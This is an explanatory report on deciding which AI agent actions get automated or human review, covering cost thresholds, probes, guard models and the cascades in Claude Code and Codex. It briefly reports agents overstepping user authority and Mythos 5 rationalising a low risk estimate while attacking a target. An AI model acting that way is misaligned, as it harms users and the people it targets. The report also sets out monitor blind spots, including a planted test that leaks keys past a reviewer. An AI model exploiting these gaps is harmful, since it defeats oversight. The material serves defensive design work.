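*H* is usually an average over very different outcomes. Suppose a mistaken command does $100 of damage 999 times in 1,000, and $10 million of damage once. The average is about $10,100. In the example, a human check after a flag is worth its cost when *H* is above $2,300, so the average justifies the check even though the typical loss of $100 would not. The average is the right figure to use. But if the disaster happened once in 10,000 mistakes instead of once in 1,000, the average would be about $1,100 and the check would no longer be worth its cost. No company has enough disasters on record to tell these two rates apart. In extremely heavy-tailed distributions, the average doesn't converge as data accumulate, because each new record loss raises it again.

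An average also treats a loss that would bankrupt the company as only a large number. In some of his work, Howard models risk aversion with an exponential utility function, which depends on a figure for risk tolerance. A company with a risk tolerance of $2 million would just about accept an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. For that company, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million is as bad as a certain loss of about $295, although the expected loss is only $10. Risk aversion can therefore justify far more scrutiny of ruinous actions than the basic inequality does. It also complicates comparisons between actions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the gain in expected utility to compare the value of information across decisions when attitude to risk matters.

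For a new kind of action, nobody knows *p*. If an agent has used a new tool 300 times without causing harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. The threshold for the human check would be $2,500 at that rate, and $250,000 if the rate were one in 10,000. Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. There is also a reason to review new actions more than the inequality alone would justify. Besides preventing immediate harm, early reviews show how often the action goes wrong, which improves every later decision about it.

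The riskiest assumption may be that a more expensive reviewer has a higher *r*. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated reviewer caught 89%. If *r₂* is lower than *r₁*, no level of harm justifies the upgrade. A person could still help by checking the commands the automated reviewer had approved. If the person's mistakes were independent of the automated reviewer's, the two together would catch about 90.5%, and the extra $2 would be worth spending only when the potential harm exceeded about $134,000.

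The catch rate *r* can also vary for the same reviewer. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which the same product let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and stopped 19.8% of the legitimate ones. Those rates would raise the $34 threshold in the first worked example to about $5,300. The catch rate can also depend on *p*. *You shall not pass* reports face-matching experiments in which people checking identity documents made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when the rare kind made up 20% of the total. A filter may therefore help a human reviewer in two ways. By raising *p*, it lowers the threshold and makes harmful actions common enough for the reviewer to expect them.

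Measuring *r* before relying on it also costs money, and the value-of-information framework applies to that expense too. In *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011), the value of learning that an algorithm works well depends on how likely that seemed beforehand and how good the best current alternative is. A company has much more to gain from measuring *r* if the new reviewer will approve database changes than if it will approve edits to scratch files.

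### Should some actions be off limits whatever the numbers?

In a 1980 essay in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard argues that calculations of this kind are ethical only when the person at risk makes them or has asked someone else to. He says nobody may impose a large risk on others without their consent, so someone who fires a gun in random directions can be stopped even if they don't want to hit anyone. By this standard, a developer may weigh the risk to its own files, but it can't decide on behalf of strangers that a 1% chance of breaking into their computers is worth taking.

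There is also a practical case for prohibitions. Estimates of expected cost are least reliable for rare disasters, where they matter most. An agent that estimates *p* itself can also reason its way to a convenient answer, as Mythos 5 did. But an operator's prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in every replay of its incident.

The usual reply is that every action carries some risk, so a ban on all risk would ban everything. Howard accepts this, which is why the principle covers only large risks, and why society has to decide how large is too large. A ban also has costs, because it blocks the action even when somebody needs it. And expected cost can itself recommend a ban. Using the same illustrative numbers as before, and counting $5 for each harmless action that a ban prevents, the cheapest policy depends on the harm as follows:

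| Harm if the action is wrong | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below $34 | Let it run |
| $34 to $25,000 | Automated review |
| $25,000 to about $99,000 | Human review |
| Above about $99,000 | Refuse every time |

The last row depends heavily on how useful the action is. If each blocked harmless action cost $5,000, always refusing would become the cheapest policy only once the harm reached about $166 million. Bans therefore make most sense for actions that an agent rarely needs, such as deleting backups during a coding task. This reply is persuasive when the company bears the losses itself. It doesn't answer Howard's objection about consent, because a stranger put at risk hasn't agreed to it, even if the expected cost is low.

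A compromise is to limit the probability of the worst outcomes instead of putting a number on how bad they are. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* describes a similar position in criminal law, where the legal scholar E.K. Cheng argues that courts should keep the chance of a false conviction acceptably low, and not only maximise overall utility. But such limits are very hard to meet when agents take many actions. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and it will accept a 1% chance per year of a ruinous one, each action can have only about a 1 in 365 million chance of being ruinous, which is too low for any realistic test of a reviewer to confirm.

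Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their adjustable threshold affects only the choice between executing and asking, so deployers can't use it to override a refusal. But the model refuses only when it judges refusal to be the most likely correct answer, so an action it misreads can still get through. Any ban that relies on a reviewer's judgment has this problem. For example, a reviewer can reliably enforce "never delete the live database" only if it can tell which database is live. A company can avoid the problem for some actions by never giving the agent the password they require.

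## Recognising high-stakes actions before they run

No company can withhold the password for everything an agent might misuse, so something has to pick out the dangerous actions, quickly and cheaply, while they are still only requests. Developers have four main options: fixed rules for types of tool, probes that read a model's internal activations, guard models trained to judge proposed actions, and the agent's own stated confidence. They differ most in the information they use:

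| | What it reads | Cost per action | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The tool's name, labels and arguments | Almost nothing | Circumstances, such as whether a database is live |
| Probe | Activations that the agent's model has already computed | Almost nothing, for anyone with access to them | Stakes that the text doesn't reveal |
| Guard model | The task, the earlier steps and the proposed action | Roughly 0.1 to 2 seconds | Facts outside the conversation, and situations unlike its training |
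| Stated confidence | Whatever the agent has taken into account | A few extra words | Confident mistakes, and how much damage they would do |

### Fixed rules

A simple rule such as "ask before using any tool that deletes something" works only if somebody knows which tools those are. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP tool's publisher can label it as read-only or destructive, and the protocol treats an unlabelled tool as destructive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, searched 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and paired the destructive tools they found with 25 open-source applications that run agents. In 60.7% of the pairs, the application's default settings would let the tool run without anyone's approval.

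If every application asked for approval unless a label declared the tool safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, all of it from destructive tools wrongly labelled safe. But for tools that looked dangerous and were not, the share of pairs in which the application asks for approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Searching for suspicious names and descriptions is a poor substitute for labels. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that searched for telltale verbs, labels, descriptions and confirmation steps. It missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories where they listed every tool.

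Rules work better if they also consider a tool call's arguments. Waghmare and Sufi rate each tool by the worst thing it can do and lower the rating only if the arguments match a narrow form they consider safer. Their classifier gives any tool it doesn't recognise the highest rating, irreversible. They warn against treating a database query as harmless just because it begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, since the functions it calls may do more than read.

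Waghmare and Sufi also compared their ratings with ones derived from the publishers' labels, and the two differed for 118 of 481 tools. If a developer wanted to require approval for anything the agent can't restore exactly and relied on the labels, they would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to Waghmare and Sufi's ratings, and require it for 41 that don't. These ratings are drafts, so some of the disagreements may come from mistakes in them.

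Even a perfect label describes only one tool call, so it can miss problems that arise from a combination of calls. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give the example of an agent with €1,500 for a trip that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the budget, and the flight is non-refundable. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools and concluded that the standard labels give only coarse hints about individual calls.

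*POLAR* tests whether a call is reversible without relying on publishers' labels. It searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one and blocks the call if it finds no adequate sequence. On airline tasks, four of six agents performed better on average with this check. The check covers only reversibility, which is one part of an action's stakes.

### Probes

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which the model's output could lead to significant harm.

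The probe's training data were synthetic. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generate pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and write a message that somebody in each might send. In one pair, residents of a coastal town want to gather evidence that a chemical plant is illegally discharging waste, and a teacher wants to revive pupils' interest in composting. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to make the two messages as similar as the situations allowed, so that the probe couldn't rely on length or tone. This produced about 8,000 messages in four languages.

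McKenzie and colleagues ran these messages through Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded the activations at layer 31 of 80, which has 8,192 numbers per token. The type of probe they favoured gives each token two scores, one for how high-stakes it seems and one for how much weight it should get. If *aₛ* is the list of activations for token *s*, and *v* and *u* are lists of the same length that the probe learns in training, then

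*score = σ(Σₛ wₛ (v · aₛ)), where wₛ = exp(u · aₛ) / Σₜ exp(u · aₜ)*

The weights *wₛ* add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average over the whole conversation, and the function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

Running the probe takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion or so that a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs. This comparison assumes that the model is already running for other reasons, so producing its activations takes no extra computation. It also assumes that whoever does the monitoring can access those activations, which a company renting a closed model usually can't.

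The probes were tested on six outside datasets: chats with harmful requests, conversations in which a model uses tools, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. They scored a random high-stakes case above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time, similar to language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

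Both methods do worse when false alarms have to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor found 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and also flag 99 harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither method is good enough alone at that false-alarm rate, and they suggest tolerating many more false alarms and passing the flagged cases to a stronger monitor. Training the probe on examples from the setting where it will be used also helps. As few as 32 examples made a significant difference, and with more the probe overtook the best monitor.

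Even these figures are probably too optimistic for agents' actions, because the test left out the hardest cases, and a company can't leave out its agents' ambiguous actions. GPT-4o rated each case from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues then removed every case that scored from 4 to 7, and every case where GPT-4o was unsure of its rating, from both the training and the test data. The probe therefore only had to distinguish cases rated 1–3 from those rated 8–10.

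Since GPT-4o supplied the labels, the probe may also have learned GPT-4o's idea of stakes rather than a more general one. To check this, McKenzie and colleagues rated 20 cases from each test set themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether the stakes were high or low 87% of the time, but with each other only 78% of the time. The labels are reasonable, but people disagree about stakes often enough that no set of labels can be entirely right.

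Only one of the six datasets involved tools, and the probe missed many of its high-stakes cases. McKenzie and colleagues attribute these misses to stakes that depend on circumstances. For instance, looking up a share price is normally trivial, but it can be high-stakes if a financial firm relies on the answer for real-time trading.

The probe also classifies whole conversations, whereas a routing rule has to classify single actions. An agent might spend hours on a hospital's records, a high-stakes subject, while nearly all its calls only read data. A probe that flagged the whole session would be correct by its own definition of high stakes but useless for deciding which call to stop. Individual words can also cause false alarms. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed.

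### Guard models

Early guard models were designed to moderate chat and work poorly on actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a family of small moderation models. Whether Llama Guard flags a command that erases an entire computer depends on the surrounding text, not on the command's irreversibility.

Chen and colleagues designed Safety Sentry, a model that chooses whether to execute, ask or refuse, specifically for actions. They set up nine real applications on their own servers, including a code host, a team chat, a password manager and a health records system, and filled them with invented data. An agent then carried out tasks in these applications without any safety checks, which produced realistic sequences of tool calls.

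Two language models independently labelled each step "execute", "ask" or "refuse", using a list of fourteen patterns. "Execute" covers plain reads and small, contained changes. "Ask" covers cases such as a payment with no amount, a file name that matches two files, second-hand permission, and irreversible actions with a large impact. "Refuse" covers actions such as sending internal data to outsiders or destroying audit records. Chen and colleagues settled the disagreements and checked the whole test set, where human agreement reached 92%. Eight of the applications supplied about half of the 9,203 labelled steps, and five public benchmarks supplied the rest. The ninth application, an email server, provided a separate test.

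After training, the model assigns probabilities *p_E*, *p_A* and *p_R* to execute, ask and refuse. If refuse has the highest probability, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

*q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)*

and executes the action if *q* is at least a threshold *τ*, or asks if it isn't. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Then *q* is 0.61. The thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error were 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system, so the model would ask in the first and go ahead in the second.

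Chen and colleagues measured over-asking, the share of actions it should have executed but asked about, and under-asking, the share it should have asked about but executed:

| | Accuracy | Over-asking | Under-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Safety Sentry's base model, before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

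The best general models got between 70% and 73% right, far behind Safety Sentry, a specialised model with only 4 billion parameters. But the general models hadn't trained on these labels, so part of the gap may reflect Safety Sentry's familiarity with the fourteen patterns rather than better judgment. The email server results support this explanation: on its 198 steps, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7's rose to 80.8%, leaving them only nine steps apart. Safety Sentry's over-asking also rose to 16.5%. Newer general models would probably narrow the gap further.

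The main results use a threshold of 0.68, which gives the lowest sum of the over-asking and under-asking rates. Chen and colleagues chose it on the test data, but a rerun with a threshold chosen in advance gave nearly the same accuracy. A bigger concern is that the sum weights needless questions and missing ones equally. If a question costs $2 and an unapproved mistake costs $10,000, the threshold should be much higher.

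Also, only 38% of the steps in the test set were safe to execute, whereas nearly every action in ordinary work is safe. Needless questions would therefore far outnumber useful ones in ordinary work, which could bring back approval fatigue.

Safety Sentry also slows the agent down. Each review took 1.57 seconds, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own step, so a task of 200 calls would take about five minutes longer. Llama Guard took 0.15 seconds but gives only a verdict, while Safety Sentry also gives a reason and sometimes a question for the user.

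*DreamGuard* (2026) describes another guard that can hold an action as well as pass or block it. It holds an action when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps. This could help with harms that no single action reveals.

### Why the right answer depends on the user

Suppose an agent is about to rename a page on a company's website. One user has told it that routine renames are fine. Another has said that a rename last quarter broke links customers relied on, and wants to approve any others. The agent should probably go ahead for the first user and ask the second. The command is the same, but the first user has already given permission, and the second user's experience is evidence that a mistake is more likely and more harmful.

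To teach the model this, Chen and colleagues attached short notes about the user to some of the tasks. Cautious notes required confirmation before irreversible changes, and permissive notes approved routine work in advance. A third kind simulated an attack with planted instructions to ignore a firm safety limit. A guard shouldn't allow any action on the basis of these notes.

Chen and colleagues then tested pairs of cases that were identical except for a note about the user that changed the correct answer. Safety Sentry got 88.4% right without the notes and 87.0% with them. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%, and GPT-5.5 from 69.6% to 52.2%. When Chen and colleagues retrained Safety Sentry without examples that included notes, its accuracy dropped from 87.5% to 74.3% on cases with notes but barely changed on the others. Using information about the user therefore seems to be a skill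 that a guard has to learn separately.

Real notes are messier than these. In a smaller test, contradictory or outdated notes reduced Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81% and raised under-asking from about 6% to 12%. A user who approved a type of payment in March may not want it in December, so such permissions should probably expire.

### The agent's own confidence

One way to choose which cases a person should review is to ask the agent how sure it is and send on the doubtful ones, since the agent has usually seen more of the task than any reviewer. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *READY or Not* with 16 agents and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives its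 confidence as a percentage.

An agent's confidence was only a moderately good guide to whether its audit was correct. When a correct and an incorrect audit by the same agent were compared, the agent was more confident in the correct one 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the agent. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%. Confidence was no better a guide for more accurate agents.

Chatrath and colleagues then worked out how much human review each agent would need. If the routing rule accepts a share *c* of the audits, a share *a* of those are correct, and reviewers get a share *h* of the rest right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

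*R = c·a + (1 − c)·h*

They assumed that *h* is 90% and didn't measure it. For each agent, they chose a confidence threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target for safety, and tested it on the other half. These are the shares of audits that went to a person:

| Reliability target | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Median of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
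| 71% | 0.8% | 12.0% | 12.5% | 33.6% | 28.7% |
| 76% | 22.4% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 100% | 38.6% |
| 80% | 37.9% | 41.6% | 59.2% | 100% | 61.5% |

The test on the second half of the cases required 95% confidence that a threshold's true reliability met the target. Some thresholds failed, including GPT-5.4's at the 71% target.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work than Claude Sonnet 5 because its confidence scores were worse at separating its good audits from its bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values, which left few possible thresholds for review, and at the higher targets the only acceptable rule was to review everything.

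The returns from human review diminish quickly. To reach the 85% target, every agent needed a person to review more than 90% of its audits. No target above 90% was possible, because the reviewers would be wrong 10% of the time. If they were right only 80% of the time, the average share of audits needing review across all tested targets would rise from 53% to 76%.

Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every "indeterminate" answer to a person and using confidence only for the others. This needed slightly less review on average, 49% instead of 53%, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The type of answer evidently helped predict mistakes in a way that the agents' confidence didn't. This suggests that a crude fixed rule is worth keeping even when an agent reports its confidence.

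These results don't transfer directly to dangerous actions. The agents stated their confidence after finishing the audit, when a reviewer could still correct it, whereas someone has to stop a deletion before it runs. Their confidence also reflects only how likely the work is to be correct, not how much damage a mistake would do. An audit that overlooks a fatal complication counts as one error, the same as a trivial slip. The method allows a separate limit on severe losses, but the experiment didn't use one.

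Self-reports are least reliable when the agent has misunderstood its situation. Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that it was attacking a real target, so a rule that escalated only when the agent put its chance of being wrong above 50% would have let it continue. An agent may also recognise a risk and act anyway.

### The cases in the middle

The second premise, that a check using little compute can recognise dangerous actions before they run, is fairly convincing for clear cases. A rule that lets an agent read a file takes almost no compute to apply, and a probe can distinguish a question about composting from one about toxic waste. Sorting these cases is worthwhile because they make up most of an agent's work.

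But choosing which actions to scrutinise matters most when the stakes are unclear, and there is much less evidence on those cases. McKenzie and colleagues removed them, and Chatrath and colleagues didn't measure stakes at all. Safety Sentry's "ask" category comes closest to a direct test. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62 out of 100 on "ask", compared with 81 on "execute" and 73 on "refuse". Safety Sentry scored 89 on "ask", but the labels it was tested against followed the same fourteen patterns as its training data.

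It's hard to do better than this while people disagree about the correct answers. One remedy would be to score a check against the damage actions do, rather than someone's opinion beforehand. Chen and colleagues were well placed to try this because their agent ran its actions on working applications, but their labels relied only on what was known before each step. Measuring damage would also show whether the few dangerous actions a check misses are minor or the worst of all.

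In the meantime, a developer can reduce the number of ambiguous actions. Many are ambiguous only because the check lacks information that someone else has. If a company records which of its databases are live, a fixed rule can identify a command that alters a live customer table without relying on a model's judgement.

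## Staged review: a cheap check first, a stronger reviewer for what it flags

A check that is too unreliable to block actions can still flag the ones that need a closer look. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute runs on every action and sends the ones it flags to a stronger reviewer, which may be a larger model, the same model with time to reason, or a person. Claude Code and Codex both use a version of this.

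### Passing on what looks dangerous, or what is uncertain

The stronger reviewer can review only the actions that the first check flags as dangerous. Suppose the first check flags 90% of dangerous actions and 10% of harmless ones, and the stronger reviewer stops 95% of the dangerous actions it sees and 5% of the harmless ones. Together, they stop 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all dangerous actions and 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of all harmless ones.

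Multiplying by a share can't increase these numbers, so the stronger reviewer can remove false alarms but can't recover a dangerous action that the first check missed. In this example, even a perfect reviewer would leave the miss rate at 10%. A false alarm from the first check uses some computing time but doesn't disturb the user, so McKenzie and colleagues suggest tolerating more of them.

The alternative is Chow's reject option, in which only the cases that the cheap check is unsure about move up. Here is an illustration with 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, where a higher score from the cheap check means more apparent danger:

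| Score | Dangerous | Harmless | If suspicious cases move up | If uncertain cases move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 1 | 9,000 | Run | Run |
| 20 to 80 | 9 | 900 | Review | Review |
| Above 80 | 10 | 80 | Review | Stop |

Suppose the reviewer stops 90% of the dangerous actions it reviews and 1% of the harmless ones. If it reviews all 999 suspicious cases, the cascade stops about 17 dangerous actions and 10 harmless ones. If it reviews only the 909 uncertain cases, the cascade stops about 18 dangerous actions and 89 harmless ones. Reviewing only uncertain cases saves work, but the reviewer can't correct the first check's high-confidence mistakes. Under either rule, the dangerous action that scored below 20 runs without review.

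### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. Interactive terminal sessions now start in this mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

When a programmer asks the agent to fix failing tests, many of its actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic divides actions into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, are on a fixed safe list and run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the programmer can inspect them afterwards with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including operating system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

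Users can add their own rules. In auto mode, Claude Code keeps narrow rules, such as one that permits a particular test command, but suspends broad ones, such as one that permits any command beginning with "python". A few actions go to the reviewer even when a rule permits them. Anthropic's example is a command that deletes the user's entire home folder.

The reviewer works in two steps. First, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to allow the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model rereads the same material with an instruction to reason carefully in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction changes, so the system has already stored nearly all of the input from the first step, and the second adds little computation beyond the reasoning itself.

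The model's instructions tell it to judge what a command would do, including the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs. It compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules and a short list of exceptions, then considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised, and a remark such as "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than authorisation.

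The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool outputs, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and instructions planted in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate probe scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent. In Anthropic's tests of other input combinations, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach when it received everything. Its miss rate was lowest when it received only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

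Hiding the outputs keeps useful information from the reviewer. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Newer versions of Claude Code address some of these gaps. They block a sweeping deletion if its target is a variable whose value appeared only in an earlier output, but the agent can try again with the target written out. Before a command that would discard changes not yet committed to version control, they also check for such changes and show the reviewer the result.

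### What the written reasoning gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the one-word filter alone and for the full cascade:

| | Ordinary calls wrongly stopped (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then written reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

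The reasoning step cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the filter flagged, but also about 11% of the flagged overreaching actions. Adding the step could only increase misses, because it reviews only the calls the filter flags. The size of the increase is much less certain, since it rests on five or six more misses among 52 cases. A rough 95% interval for the final miss rate of 17% runs from 9% to 30%.

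The filter alone would make long tasks impractical. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after an average of about 235 calls, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but many of those blocks may have been mistakes. Anthropic also doesn't specify how many of its 10,000 test calls were reads and edits that skip the filter, so the rate could be higher among the calls that reach it.

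Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had authorised. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a project), and the reviewer took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

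These mistakes probably happened mainly in the reasoning step, since a one-word verdict leaves no explanation to examine. Longer reasoning may have given the model more chances to mistake a loosely related remark for consent. But the reasoning step also drops the instruction to err on the side of blocking, which could be the cause instead.

Anthropic has since decided that the user's consent is not enough for some actions. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer should also enforce prohibitions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it can lose them when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must be guaranteed.

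Whether the reasoning step is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the earlier illustrative example, where one action in 1,000 is harmful and each wrongful stop loses $5, removing the filter's false alarms saves about 40 cents per action. The additional misses outweigh this saving once the average harm exceeds about $3,900. Above that, it would be better to let the filter's block stand or have a person review the action. Anthropic likewise advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

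The published rates may also be out of date. Anthropic measured them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, but the default is now Sonnet 5. Later tests on other sets of dangerous actions gave miss rates of 11% and 7%.

### Codex and its sandbox

Codex uses its sandbox to decide which actions need review. Anything the sandbox allows, such as changing files in a chosen folder, runs without review. The agent has to request approval for anything else, such as downloading a package or editing a file outside that folder. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a separate reviewer instead of the user.

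The sandbox limits what an unreviewed action can do, so unlike a filter that has to recognise danger, it offers some protection even against dangers nobody thought of. It helps less with outside tools, because whether a call to one needs approval depends partly on the tool's labels, which can be missing or wrong.

The reviewer is GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. Trębacz and colleagues chose a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only commands, though it rarely does.

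When the reviewer denies a request, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end Codex's turn. The user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. These counts show that the system rarely interrupts anyone, but they don't measure how often its decisions are right. The reviewer may have denied some harmless actions or approved some dangerous ones.

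To estimate false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, the false-alarm rate on these requests was 0.9%. But people often approve requests without reading them carefully, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

Dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's ordinary traffic to measure misses, so Trębacz and colleagues relied largely on synthetic cases:

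| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running an attacker's code, leaking secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench (Hard), scored over whole runs | 96.1% |

The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% comes mostly from cases that the reviewer classed as too minor to block, and Trębacz and colleagues often agreed with that classification. The MonitoringBench figure uses a more lenient standard than the others because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even a harmless one or one taken after the damage was done.

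Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and Claude Code's caught 83%, but the difference doesn't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. On Anthropic's synthetic cases of data leaks, Claude Code's reviewer caught 94.3%.

### Where each design doesn't look

The two systems leave different things unchecked:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
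|---|---|---|
| Actions that normally run without review | Reading files, editing files in the project, and whatever the user's narrow rules permit | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Information the reviewer never receives | The agent's explanations and most tool outputs | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Review of other actions | One-word filter, then written reasoning if flagged | One review at low reasoning effort |

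Suppose an attacker has added a test that posts the project's secret keys to a website. In Claude Code, the command to run the tests normally goes to the reviewer, but the reviewer can't see the contents of a test file that the agent didn't write. It could easily approve the command, since the user wanted the tests run. In Codex, the same command runs without review, but the attack fails because the sandbox has no network access. If the agent then requests network access to get the test to pass, the reviewer has a chance to find out why the test needs it.

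If the agent itself decides to delete a folder of unfinished work inside the project, Claude Code sends the deletion to the reviewer with a note that the folder contains uncommitted changes. Codex lets the agent change that folder, so the deletion probably runs without review. A sandbox is good at keeping harm inside a boundary but does little to protect valuable things already inside it. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, and using it with the reviewer would give a programmer some protection in both cases.

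### How much cascades save

A cascade costs as much as running the cheap check on every case plus running the stronger reviewer on the cases it flags. If the check is nearly free and flags 10% of cases, the cascade costs about 90% less than sending everything to the reviewer. It is harder to tell whether the cascade's decisions are as good, and the answer depends heavily on the cases used to test it.

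McKenzie and colleagues paired their probe, trained on synthetic conversations, with each of several language-model monitors. Each cascade sent its monitor the cases where the probe was least certain and averaged the two scores. When the monitor was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sending it 40% of cases worked as well as sending it all of them. In general, the cascades matched the stronger monitors with a half to a third of the compute. Even monitors that were worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests that they made different mistakes. But no cascade beat the best monitor, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, used on every case.

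McKenzie and colleagues treated the cases closest to the median score as uncertain. This works when half of the cases are high-stakes, as in their test sets, because the median then falls near the boundary between the two groups. But nearly all of an agent's ordinary actions are harmless, so the median case would be harmless too. A company that copied this rule would use its reviews on routine actions and miss many of the dangerous ones.

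*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead used fixed thresholds to detect people asking Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. A probe on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the clear cases, and a language model judged the rest. A cascade with Flash as the judge had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. In the paper's main comparison, the language model handled 8% of prompts, but its share of the cost may differ because prompts ranged from a few words to about a million tokens. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products.

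Sending more than the best share of prompts to the language model increased the cascade's error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more expensive model, was also a worse choice than Flash at every level of cost. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed 16% of short attack prompts, compared with Flash's 9%. However, Kramár and colleagues had limited how much Pro could reason, and it might do better with more reasoning.

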